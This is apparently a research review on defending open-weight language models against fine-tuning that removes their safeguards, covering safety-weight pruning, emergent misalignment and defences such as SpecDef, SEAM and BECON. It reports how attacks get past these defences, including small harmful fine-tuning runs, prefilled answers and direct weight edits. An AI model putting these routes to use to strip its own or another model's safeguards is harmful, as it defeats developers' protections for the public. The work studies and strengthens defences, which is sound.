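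Pruning made the models somewhat worse at following instructions on harmless requests and more likely to refuse them, including requests for ordinary financial advice. Refusal alone does not explain the drop in harmful answers, because when Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

The pruned weights contribute to producing harmful content but much less to recognising it. After pruning, the models could still identify harmful requests and explain the risks, although the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of the answer to get past a refusal. The harmful knowledge also remained, since fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, though some of them imitated the form of dangerous instructions without usable content. Pruning is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who trains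 on harmful data, though it helps against accidental erosion of safety.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues tested subspaces made from the largest directions of an update, and such a test can easily miss a small set of weights. A change to the single weight in row $i$ and column $j$ has only one output direction, the one for row $i$. The smallest subspace of output directions that contains this change also contains changes to every other weight in the row, so in a matrix with 4,096 columns, a projection that removes the one weight's change also removes changes to the 4,095 others. A set of 40,000 weights scattered across a model could therefore matter a great deal for harmful answers without this method detecting it.

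The studies also had different targets. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for what alignment training adds, including refusals, while Orgad and colleagues looked for what a model uses to write a harmful answer once it has stopped refusing. Pruning the weights for either refusal or harmful answers left the other intact. A model could have separable weights for harmful answers even if everything it learned in alignment training were thoroughly mixed with its other skills.

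Alignment training may create the separation. Orgad and colleagues pruned checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-3-7B's training. In the early checkpoints, pruning that reduced harmful answers by more than refusal could explain also damaged general ability. The separation became clear only after DPO had trained the model to prefer acceptable answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which can follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed no separation once the researchers disabled refusal. Developers might therefore be able to train for the separation deliberately, although nobody designed this training to produce it.

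Whether a release-time defence works, however, depends less on which weights a model uses now than on which ones it could learn to use. Pruning shows that the original network needs certain weights to produce harmful answers, but an attacker can retrain the pruned weights or train other weights to replace them. The 30-example attack shows that this takes little data.

### A shared direction for broad misalignment

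Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad data, gives another reason to suspect a common mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Soligo and colleagues, who computed a "misalignment direction" in the activations of each of several models fine-tuned on different bad datasets. The directions were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues added that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If every harmful dataset led to the same direction, a defender could prepare against all of them by hindering that direction.

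The pruning experiments support the same conclusion. Orgad and colleagues identified weights that contribute to emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They pruned these weights from the original model and then fine-tuned it. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment on other subjects, and pruning weights found with one dataset often reduced the misalignment caused by another. Pruning the weights found in the earlier experiment, which support direct answers to harmful requests, did not reduce emergent misalignment, so the model appears to use different weights for different kinds of harmful behaviour.

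All three datasets consist of questions and advice, and this turns out to matter. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of directions with other formats, the similarity largely disappeared:

| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.04 |
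| Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction made the Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice more misaligned. A defender who calibrated on advice could therefore worsen the misalignment caused by data in another format.

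Li and colleagues propose a simpler account, in which misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful for more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model at once.

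### How curvature can undo an initial separation

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that benign fine-tuning would not necessarily be safe even if safety depended on a small subspace and the gradient started out perpendicular to it. Their reasons are that real updates are not random and that their direction changes during training. A random update to a model with $n$ weights has on average only a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length in any given subspace of $d$ dimensions, which is one part in a million for 8 billion weights and 8,000 sensitive directions.

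The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures sensitivity, meaning how strongly small changes in the weights alter the probabilities of a model's answers. If the released model is already optimal for safety, an update $\Delta$ reduces safety by about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\mathsf T}F\Delta$. The sensitive subspace consists of the few directions in which $F$ is large.

Now treat gradient descent as a continuous motion, with time $t$ equal to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The weights move with velocity $-g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the benign loss. As they move, $g$ changes at a rate set by the benign Hessian $H$, and the path becomes

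$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

If $g$ has no component in the sensitive subspace, the first term does no damage. But $Hg$ may have one, and the path then bends into the subspace by an amount proportional to $t^2$. Safety loss depends on the square of that amount, so it grows as $t^4$.

An example with two weights makes this concrete. Let the benign loss be $-a+qab$ and the safety loss $\tfrac12\lambda b^2$, with both weights starting at zero. The benign gradient is initially $(-1,0)$, which is perpendicular to the sensitive direction $b$. Training raises $a$ to about $t$, and this creates a slope of about $qt$ along $b$. The weight $b$ then drifts to about $-qt^2/2$, for a safety loss of

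$$\frac{\lambda q^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. The general result has the same form, with $\lambda q^2$ replaced by $\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly $Hg$ points into the sensitive subspace.

Because of the fourth power, damage from curvature starts slowly and then accelerates. Ordinary overlap would do more damage at first. If the benign gradient had a component of 0.1 along $b$ from the start, $b$ would drift by about $0.1t$ and the safety loss would grow as $t^2$. With $q=1$, that drift would exceed the drift from curvature until $t=0.2$. The measured cosines in the previous section were small but mostly not zero, so first-order overlap could account for much of the early damage in practice.

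Springer and colleagues' claim that the loss of safety is inevitable holds only under their conditions. One of these is that $\gamma$ is greater than zero, so the theorem assumes the bending rather than proving it. The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on safety loss subtracts an error term of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$, so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. This error does not arise in the two-weight example because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic, but that is not guaranteed for a language model.

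Springer and colleagues tested part of the theory by computing the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. They found that a few directions dominated. Some concentration was certain in advance, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, but the steep decline among the largest eigenvalues is better evidence that a few directions dominate.

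They also calculated $\Delta^{\mathsf T}F\Delta$ for the actual updates from seven datasets. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for dialogue summaries or maths. It did not clearly distinguish the subset of Alpaca that He and colleagues had selected for its harmful-looking gradients, and with LoRA it did not track harmfulness well. Computing the score also requires the finished update, so a developer has to train the model first.

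The fourth-power law remains untested. Springer and colleagues did not measure how safety changed during training, and they did not estimate $\gamma$, which they consider too computationally demanding. Safety also did not decline in some of their runs. After LoRA training on 100 maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before. The same data raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63. If curvature causes the damage, its strength must vary greatly between models.

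### Training on the least conflicting examples

A low initial overlap does not keep a model safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 steps. They did the same with two versions that had received extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 6.2% for the original model and 0% for the other two. The table shows the rate after fine-tuning on random examples and on those that two earlier methods ranked as least dangerous.

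| Model before fine-tuning | 100 random examples | 100 lowest by the method of He and colleagues | 100 lowest by the method of Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| Extra safety training, 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra safety training, 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Fine-tuning on examples whose gradients were least similar to harmful ones did less damage, but attack success still exceeded 52%. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how badly safety fails, but that safety can fail without it. Even if a defender made harmful and benign gradients perpendicular at release, benign users could therefore still erode the safeguards.

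The test does not rule out every form of conflict. Guo and colleagues ranked examples by their similarity to harmful gradients without subtracting their similarity to refusals, and He and colleagues had found that this simpler ranking can mislead. Guan and colleagues rank examples by the size of their gradients, which does not measure conflict. The lowest-ranked examples in Alpaca are only the least conflicting ones available.

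Training on 100 random examples also lowered the original Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so some of its loss of safety may come from general damage. The evidence from Qwen2.5-7B is cleaner because its attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than five points.

### Drift in the last layers

Guo and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still represents a harmful request as harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts the computation near the output that turns this representation into a refusal. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals, which they call sharpness, through each stage of training. Extra safety training lowered it about 100-fold in most layers. Benign fine-tuning then raised it 11.2-fold in one weight matrix in the last layer, while the equivalent sharpness for a science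 quiz rose 1.2-fold.

This seems to contradict Springer and colleagues, who place safety in sharply curved directions. Both studies find that a few directions dominate, but Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the curvature small overall. This may be because Guo and colleagues compute the Fisher matrix from gradients for a fixed refusal, which shrink as the model becomes more confident in refusing. In the toy model that begins with "Sorry" or "Sure", the error signal for a refusal is $(-0.1,0.1)$ when "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9 and $(-0.5,0.5)$ when it has a probability of 0.5. The squared length, which sets the scale of the Fisher matrix, is 25 times greater in the second case. Lost refusals could therefore cause the rise in sharpness after fine-tuning, rather than result from it. This would not explain why sharpness rose in the last layer and kept falling in the middle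 ones, so the location of the rise is the more informative part of the finding.

To test where in the network the change occurs, Guo and colleagues copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the output of the last layer restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. Nearly full recovery is expected there, because only a normalisation and the final readout follow that layer. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that much of the change happens in the later layers.

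The ease of restoring safety supports their account better. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without further training, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with the most safety training. Such small interventions could hardly have retaught the model which requests are harmful. Orgad and colleagues also found that models still recognise harm when other parts of their behaviour change.

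Limiting the update delayed the damage. With LoRA, the attack success rate on the original Llama model was 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Springer and colleagues recommend defences that track the sensitive directions as training changes them. A release-time defence cannot do that, so it would have to work without adjustment at all the weights a user's training might reach.

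## A defence that slows all training alike

A defence that works the same way whatever the training data does not need to locate safety within the network. Rosati and colleagues concede that SpecDef (short for spectral deformation) prevents training on every kind of data, which makes it the clearest example of a defence that slows benign training along with harmful training.

### Why steep curvature forces small steps

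Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to make gradient descent take more steps: placing the weights in a bad local minimum, moving them farther from the attacker's goal, and raising the curvature. Bad local minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the updates. Moving the weights farther away doesn't work well either, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, so raising the curvature is the remaining option.

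Let $L$ be the largest curvature of the loss. As in the earlier quadratic examples, the learning rate has to stay below $2/L$, so a larger $L$ means smaller steps for every weight. Nesterov's accelerated method has the best guarantee of any method that uses only gradients. On a smooth convex loss, it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum after

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

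steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta^*$ the optimum. Making $L$ ten thousand times larger makes this number about a hundred times larger. Like the bound for strongly convex losses, however, this is only a sufficient number of steps and does not prove that training will be slow.

The limit on the learning rate matters more in practice. Rosati and colleagues found that many language models fail to learn at rates below about $10^{-6}$, at least in runs of ordinary length. If the defender raises the curvature until the largest stable rate is below the smallest useful one, an attacker can't train the model effectively at any rate.

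### Changing the curvature but not the answers

SpecDef raises the curvature by enlarging singular values of the weight matrices. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. The defender multiplies the largest few by a number $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and inserts a new layer $R=U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\mathsf T}$ directly after the old one. The two layers together compute

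$$R\,\big(U\tilde\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}\big)=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}=W,$$

so the model gives the same answers as before, apart from rounding errors. In most of the language experiments, Rosati and colleagues enlarged the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen matrices. For ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the whole procedure takes less than 15 seconds. It needs the weights, the multiplier and a choice of layers, but no examples of harmful or benign text.

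A toy model shows how this hinders training elsewhere in the network. Its output is $wx_1+vx_2$, with both weights equal to 1. The defender replaces $w$ with two weights applied in sequence, $p=1{,}000$ and $q=0.001$, and leaves $v$ alone. The model is then trained on two examples, with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, using half the sum of the squared errors as the loss. Before the change, a learning rate of 1 fits both examples in a single step. Afterwards, the curvature along $q$ is $p^2$, or one million, and any learning rate above 0.000002 makes $q$ overshoot by more at each step. At half that rate, 0.000001, $v$ needs about 4.6 million steps to lose 99% of its error.

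The experiments mostly used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, but in the toy model this does not overcome the uneven curvature. AdamW's early steps move every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, and $p$ then multiplies the movement of $q$. With $p$ at one million and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a single step changes the original output of 1 by about 10, which breaks the model before it can learn.

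For real networks, Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest singular value of the Hessian $H$. Part of the Hessian often has the form $AWB$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and the factors $A$ and $B$ depend on the activations and sometimes on other weights. Then

$$\sigma_1(H)\;\ge\;\sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(B)\,\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2,$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th largest singular value and the cosines measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. Enlarging $\sigma_1(W)$ raises the bound in proportion, unless a cosine or another factor is zero. In tiny three-layer networks, raising the singular value from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest singular value of the Hessian from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

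The defender did not use any data, but the fine-tuning data can still affect the curvature through the activations. In the toy model, training only on examples with $x_1=0$ produces no curvature along $q$, and $v$ learns at full speed. But the top singular directions of a language model's matrices are probably active on almost any text, so a user is unlikely to avoid them by chance. In another small experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with random targets, and training took more steps as the singular values grew. This slowdown is unsurprising because they set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the curvature, but the experiment does show that the effect occurs even on data with no content.

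### What happened in training

Before any fine-tuning, the defended model scored within one point of the original on each of four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, Winogrande, ARC and HellaSwag), even with a multiplier of one billion.

To test resistance, the researchers started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose knowledge of hazardous biology had been suppressed by ELM, an unlearning method. They trained it on about 1,000 WMDP biology questions for up to 510 steps and tested it on 255 others. A run ended when accuracy passed 60%, which counted as a successful attack, or when the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) doubled on Wikipedia text. Rosati and colleagues count a doubling as a successful defence because it leaves the attacker with a damaged model.

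The table shows the average number of steps to 60% accuracy for some of the defences they compared. RMU is the unlearning method Li and colleagues published with WMDP, RepNoise is designed to turn the model's representations of harmful text into noise, and TAR is the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

| Model | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3\times10^{-5}$ |
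|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef, $\alpha=10{,}000$ | diverged | diverged | diverged | diverged |

All ten earlier defences in the full comparison, including a model with filtered pretraining data, failed at the highest learning rate, within 126 steps on average. Seven lasted all 510 steps at the lowest rate, so a tester who tried only that rate would have thought them secure. Differences in learning rate may help explain why published estimates differ. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that dozens of steps undo current methods, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the limit for the best unlearning methods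 at several hundred.

With SpecDef, every run in this comparison diverged by the first check, after ten steps. This does not measure how much SpecDef slows learning, because the models diverged before they learned anything. The researchers also did not try learning rates below $10^{-6}$, a rate at which undefended models had not learned within 510 steps.

SpecDef needed larger multipliers in some other tests. When the researchers trained on harmful answers from BeaverTails, some runs survived a multiplier of 10,000 at most of the learning rates, but none survived one million. Of three optimisers that adapt to curvature, Sophia failed at a multiplier of 1,000, AdaHessian at 10,000 and Muon at 100,000. Multipliers that are too small can speed up training, because they enlarge the gradients without making the steps unstable.

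None of the main experiments fine-tunes a defended language model on a benign task. The closest is a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, in which the attacker tries to restore Van Gogh's style after its removal. Pictures in that style are harmless, and his paintings are out of copyright. With a multiplier of 10,000 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the defended model produced only black images. At $10^{-6}$ and below, however, it recovered the style about as well as an undefended model trained at the usual rate. A multiplier of one million kept the style from returning at every rate tested, down to $10^{-7}$.

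The language experiments also give indirect evidence about benign users. Within ten steps, training on biology questions ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary Wikipedia text, so the damage extended beyond biology. A hospital that fine-tuned the same model on its discharge letters, with the same settings, would very probably ruin it too.

### What benchmarks cannot detect

SpecDef meets the stability requirement almost perfectly but fails the trainability requirement. An unchanged MMLU score therefore doesn't show whether a defence is selective, since SpecDef would pass the same test.

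Measuring a model's outputs cannot show whether a defence spares benign users. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that changes which leave every output the same can still change how gradient descent moves. After one such change, a model with 6.9 billion parameters needed a median of 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions, up from 125. Testing whether a defence spares benign users therefore requires benign fine-tuning, ideally over a range of learning rates.

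### Accidents and adversaries

Rosati and colleagues also prove that their own method has a limit. An attacker who knows enough can restore fast training with overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. The result covers any defence that slows training by raising curvature through the weight matrices, and under their assumptions no other part of the network lets a defender raise it without limit. Larger multipliers help little, because the attacker's overhead grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier. In a test on a small model with a multiplier of ten million, undoing the defence raised the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

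For this reason they recommend SpecDef only for safety, by which they mean preventing accidents such as the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found, and not for security against motivated attackers. They argue that even a defence that forced attackers to spend heavily would deter only those with little skill or money, not a state that wanted weapons.

The distinction is sound, but SpecDef is poorly suited to the safety side. Someone who removes a safeguard by accident is a benign user trying to fine-tune the model for something else. SpecDef prevents the accident by preventing the fine-tuning, which a developer could justify only for a model that nobody is supposed to train. It does discriminate between users, but unhelpfully, because it stops those who don't know how to remove it, whatever their purpose.

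### Tying curvature to particular data

SpecDef slows benign training too, but other defences may not. Rosati and colleagues found that models protected by earlier defences had weights with singular values much like those of the original model, so those defences had not raised curvature throughout the network. Some of these models could still learn unrelated tasks. The researchers suspect that the earlier defences instead make the loss flat for particular data, by aligning the activations with directions in which the weight matrices have small singular values. Their experiments show that this flatness is even easier to undo than SpecDef.

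They suggest that future work combine the two ideas and tie high curvature to particular data, citing the linear analysis of Zheng and colleagues. In the toy model, this would require harmful examples to use $x_1$ and benign ones not to. The steep direction would then limit the learning rate only for harmful training. In a language model, the defender would have to enlarge singular values along directions that harmful text activates strongly and benign text hardly activates, rather than along the top directions that nearly all text uses.

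## Defences that make harmful and benign gradients behave differently

Unlike SpecDef, three other defences need samples of harmful text. SEAM changes the angle between harmful and benign gradients, BECON makes harmful gradients smaller, and the Unidirectional Safety Gate stops the gradients of certain examples before they reach most of the network.

### SEAM: harmful training that ruins the model

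An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of why defences erode as training continues, points out. Most defences try to keep the model harmless. SEAM, the self-destructive defence of Wang and colleagues, also tries to make the model useless to anyone who trains it on harmful data. Before release, the developer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}+\beta\cos(g_H,g_B).$$

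The first term falls as harmful answers become less likely. Lowering it moves the released model farther from the attacker's goal, so the attacker needs more steps. The second term is the ordinary loss on refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same harmful requests. The third is the gradient alignment, which Wang and colleagues computed from 4,000 harmful BeaverTails examples and 4,000 benign Alpaca examples. Once the alignment is negative, each extra step the attacker takes should do more damage.

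To lower the alignment, the developer has to know how both gradients change as the weights move, which depends on the Hessian. For a model with 7 billion weights, that matrix has about 49 quintillion entries. Wang and colleagues avoid it by computing each gradient at two nearby points and using

$$H\delta\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon\delta)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\delta$ is the direction of interest and $\epsilon$ a small distance. A distance of 0.001 worked well. Much smaller or larger values damaged the model before any attack or weakened the defence.

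The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, with and without SEAM. In the table, the harmful score is a classifier's average output for its "harmful" label, and the general score is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmful score | Undefended: general score | SEAM: harmful score | SEAM: general score |
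|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At the lower learning rates, the defended model remained mostly harmless but lost some general ability. At the two highest rates, its general score fell to about chance level for four-option questions. Sample answers at those rates were strings of words such as "to", "the" and "you", so the near-zero harmfulness scores reflect incoherence more than refusal.

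The opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues left out the alignment term, harmful training hardly affected general scores. When they kept the term but reduced its weight $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, the attack succeeded at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, with a harmful score of 67.5 and a general score of 47.3.

Benign fine-tuning worked about as well as on the undefended model. Accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.4% on SST2, from 90.0% to 89.7% on AGNews and from 18.8% to 17.3% on GSM8K. The small loss on GSM8K deserves the most attention because the model had the most left to learn on that task. However, all three tasks are far from the harmful subjects in BeaverTails.

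Wang and colleagues ran a test closer to the difficult cases, fine-tuning both models on 2,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. The defended model's rate of wrongly refusing safe prompts fell from 16% to 8%, and its general score rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the undefended model after the same training. The first-order identity predicts this reduced erosion of refusals for opposed gradients.

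The test was lenient because it used LoRA, and even harmful training with LoRA did little damage to the defended model, leaving general scores of 48.6 and 47.7 in two attacks. A benign LoRA run might therefore avoid the collapse even if its gradients resembled harmful ones. The test measured refusals and general ability, but not whether the model could learn difficult material in a sensitive field.

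### Unfamiliar harm and mixed data

To test whether SEAM generalises, Wang and colleagues built it with seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. The model still collapsed at the highest learning rate, with a general score of 26.6. At the lowest, it reached a harmful score of 11.7 and kept a general score of 49.7. The researchers count a model as compromised if its harmful score exceeds 10 and its general score exceeds 30, so this attack narrowly succeeded by their standard. The model was still much less harmful than the undefended one, which had a harmful score of 27.1.

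Results were also less uniform on other models than on Llama-2. A defended Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters had a harmful score of 17.5 and a general score of 40.4 after training at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which again counts as compromised. At the next higher rate, it collapsed completely. So between the settings where a model resists and those where it self-destructs, there can be some where it does neither.

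Mixed data produce a different pattern. After training on 80% Alpaca and 20% harmful data, the defended model had a harmful score of 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended one, but its general score stayed at 50.8. The model resisted without collapsing. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and an alignment of −0.5. The mixed gradient is $0.2g_H+0.8g_B$, and its inner products with the separate gradients are

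$$g_H\cdot(0.2g_H+0.8g_B)=-0.2,\qquad g_B\cdot(0.2g_H+0.8g_B)=0.7.$$

A gradient descent step on the mixed data therefore raises the harmful loss and lowers the benign one. This would help a company whose fine-tuning data accidentally contain some harmful text, since the model would learn the benign task but not the harmful behaviour, and might even become less harmful.

However, unless two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small step lowers both losses. At an alignment of −0.5, the attacker's most direct route damages the model, but other routes may not. When Wang and colleagues added a benign term to the attacker's loss, with a weight of up to 0.2, the harmful score stayed below 10. They left for future work any attacks designed specifically to preserve general ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later reported that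 outside testers could overcome SEAM.

SEAM also does almost nothing against an attacker who edits the weights directly instead of using gradient descent. Edits that suppress refusals succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with SEAM and 99% without it. SEAM was also not designed for harmful reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards instead of example answers. *Token Buncher* (2025) offers a separate defence against this kind of training and combines it with a modified SEAM.

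### What the gradient plots show

Wang and colleagues support their account with plots of gradients from 100 harmful and 100 benign batches. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them by the amount of variation. For one weight matrix in the undefended model, the two groups overlapped when plotted on the second and third components. In the corresponding plot for the model with SEAM, they lay on opposite sides.

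The researchers call the undefended model's gradients inseparable and suggest that this helps explain why benign fine-tuning weakens refusals. But they plotted the second and third components because the first already distinguished harmful from benign gradients in every model, including the undefended one. The overlap appears only when the plot omits this first component, which by definition carries the most variation. A defender could therefore tell these batches apart before applying SEAM, at least in this matrix.

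Each point is also an average over a batch, and averages are easier to separate than single examples. BeaverTails and Alpaca differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so a difference along the first component may not be due to harmfulness.

The angles in the plots are weak evidence that SEAM made harmful and benign gradients oppose each other. Wang and colleagues report angles of more than 90 degrees between the projections of the two groups in several parts of the network. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the overall mean first, which can make two groups look opposed even if their original gradients weren't, as in Giordani's plots of insecure-code gradients. The model collapses under harmful training, but not when the alignment term is removed, which is much better evidence.

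### BECON: a flat and badly conditioned harmful loss

BECON is the defence of Nguyen and colleagues that places the released weights on a plateau of the harmful loss and tries to raise the condition number of its Hessian. They argue that the condition number is not enough by itself, and prove a lower bound that shows what is missing. For a strongly convex loss with a condition number $\kappa$ above 2, and for most usable learning rates, the remaining loss after $t+1$ steps satisfies

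$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1})-\mathcal{L}^*\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*\big)\;-\;C\sum_{i=0}^{t}\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t-i)}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $C=\big(\eta-\tfrac{1}{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\big)\big(1-\tfrac{1}{\kappa^2}\big)$. (The published sum starts at $i=1$, but the proof's recursion also produces a term for $i=0$.) A large condition number keeps the first part of the bound high, but large gradients can make the second part outweigh it, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

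The earlier example loss, $\tfrac12(100a^2+b^2)$, illustrates both cases with a learning rate of 0.01. From $a=0$, $b=1$, the gradient has length 1 and the starting loss is 0.5. The bound guarantees a loss of at least 0.475 after one step, and the actual loss is 0.490. From $a=1$, $b=0$, where a single step reaches the minimum, the gradient has length 100 and the bound is about −50. The results differ only because the loss is steeper at the second starting point.

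A small harmful gradient might seem to suggest that the model has already learned to give harmful answers. That doesn't follow if the smallest curvature is also small. For a strongly convex loss,

$$\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2}{2\sigma_{\max}}\le\mathcal{L}-\mathcal{L}^*\le\frac{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}.$$

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the smallest curvature is 1, the remaining loss is at most 0.005, so the model would be very close to the harmful optimum. If the smallest curvature is 0.001, the remaining loss can be as high as 5. BECON therefore needs low curvature in some direction to keep the model on a plateau far from the attacker's goal. It also trains the model on refusals throughout.

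Computing the extreme curvatures of a language model is impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues use gradient lengths instead. They divide each batch of harmful examples into groups of four and compute a gradient for each group. BECON is designed to lengthen the longest of these gradients and shorten the shortest. Their squared lengths give rough bounds on the largest and smallest nonzero curvature in an approximation of the Hessian. In a check on one small component of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the condition number rose as intended. But lengthening a harmful gradient also makes the loss steeper for those examples, which works against the plateau.

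High curvature can also make the plateau narrow. If the harmful gradient has a length of 0.01 at release and the curvature in some direction is 10, moving the weights by 0.01 in that direction changes the gradient by about 0.1, ten times its original length. The lower bound depends on the gradients at every step of the attack, but BECON controls them only at the released weights and a short distance away.

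Harmful training eventually gets past the defence. The table shows harmful scores for BECON and two earlier defences in the open-weight test on Llama-2-7B. Booster is also designed to reduce how much a small harmful step lowers the harmful loss, but it has no terms for the condition number.

| Epochs of harmful training | BECON | Booster | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 16.3 |
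| 20 | 27.5 | 24.3 | 15.7 |
| 50 | 50.2 | 48.8 | 43.4 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Their comparison includes no undefended model, so it doesn't show how much BECON slows it. Most of the figures come from single runs, which may be unrepresentative. When the researchers repeated the 20-epoch test twice, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed close to 25.

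The near tie with Booster suggests that the condition-number terms add little against an attacker who trains only on harmful data. They helped more in the hosted test, where harmful examples made up a fifth of a maths dataset. Ordinary refusal training gave a harmful score of 23.9 in that test. Adding the condition-number terms reduced it to 20.1, adding the plateau term to 10.4, and adding both to 3.7. Zheng and colleagues' earlier condition-number method, adapted to language models, did slightly worse than ordinary refusal training.

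### What BECON costs benign users

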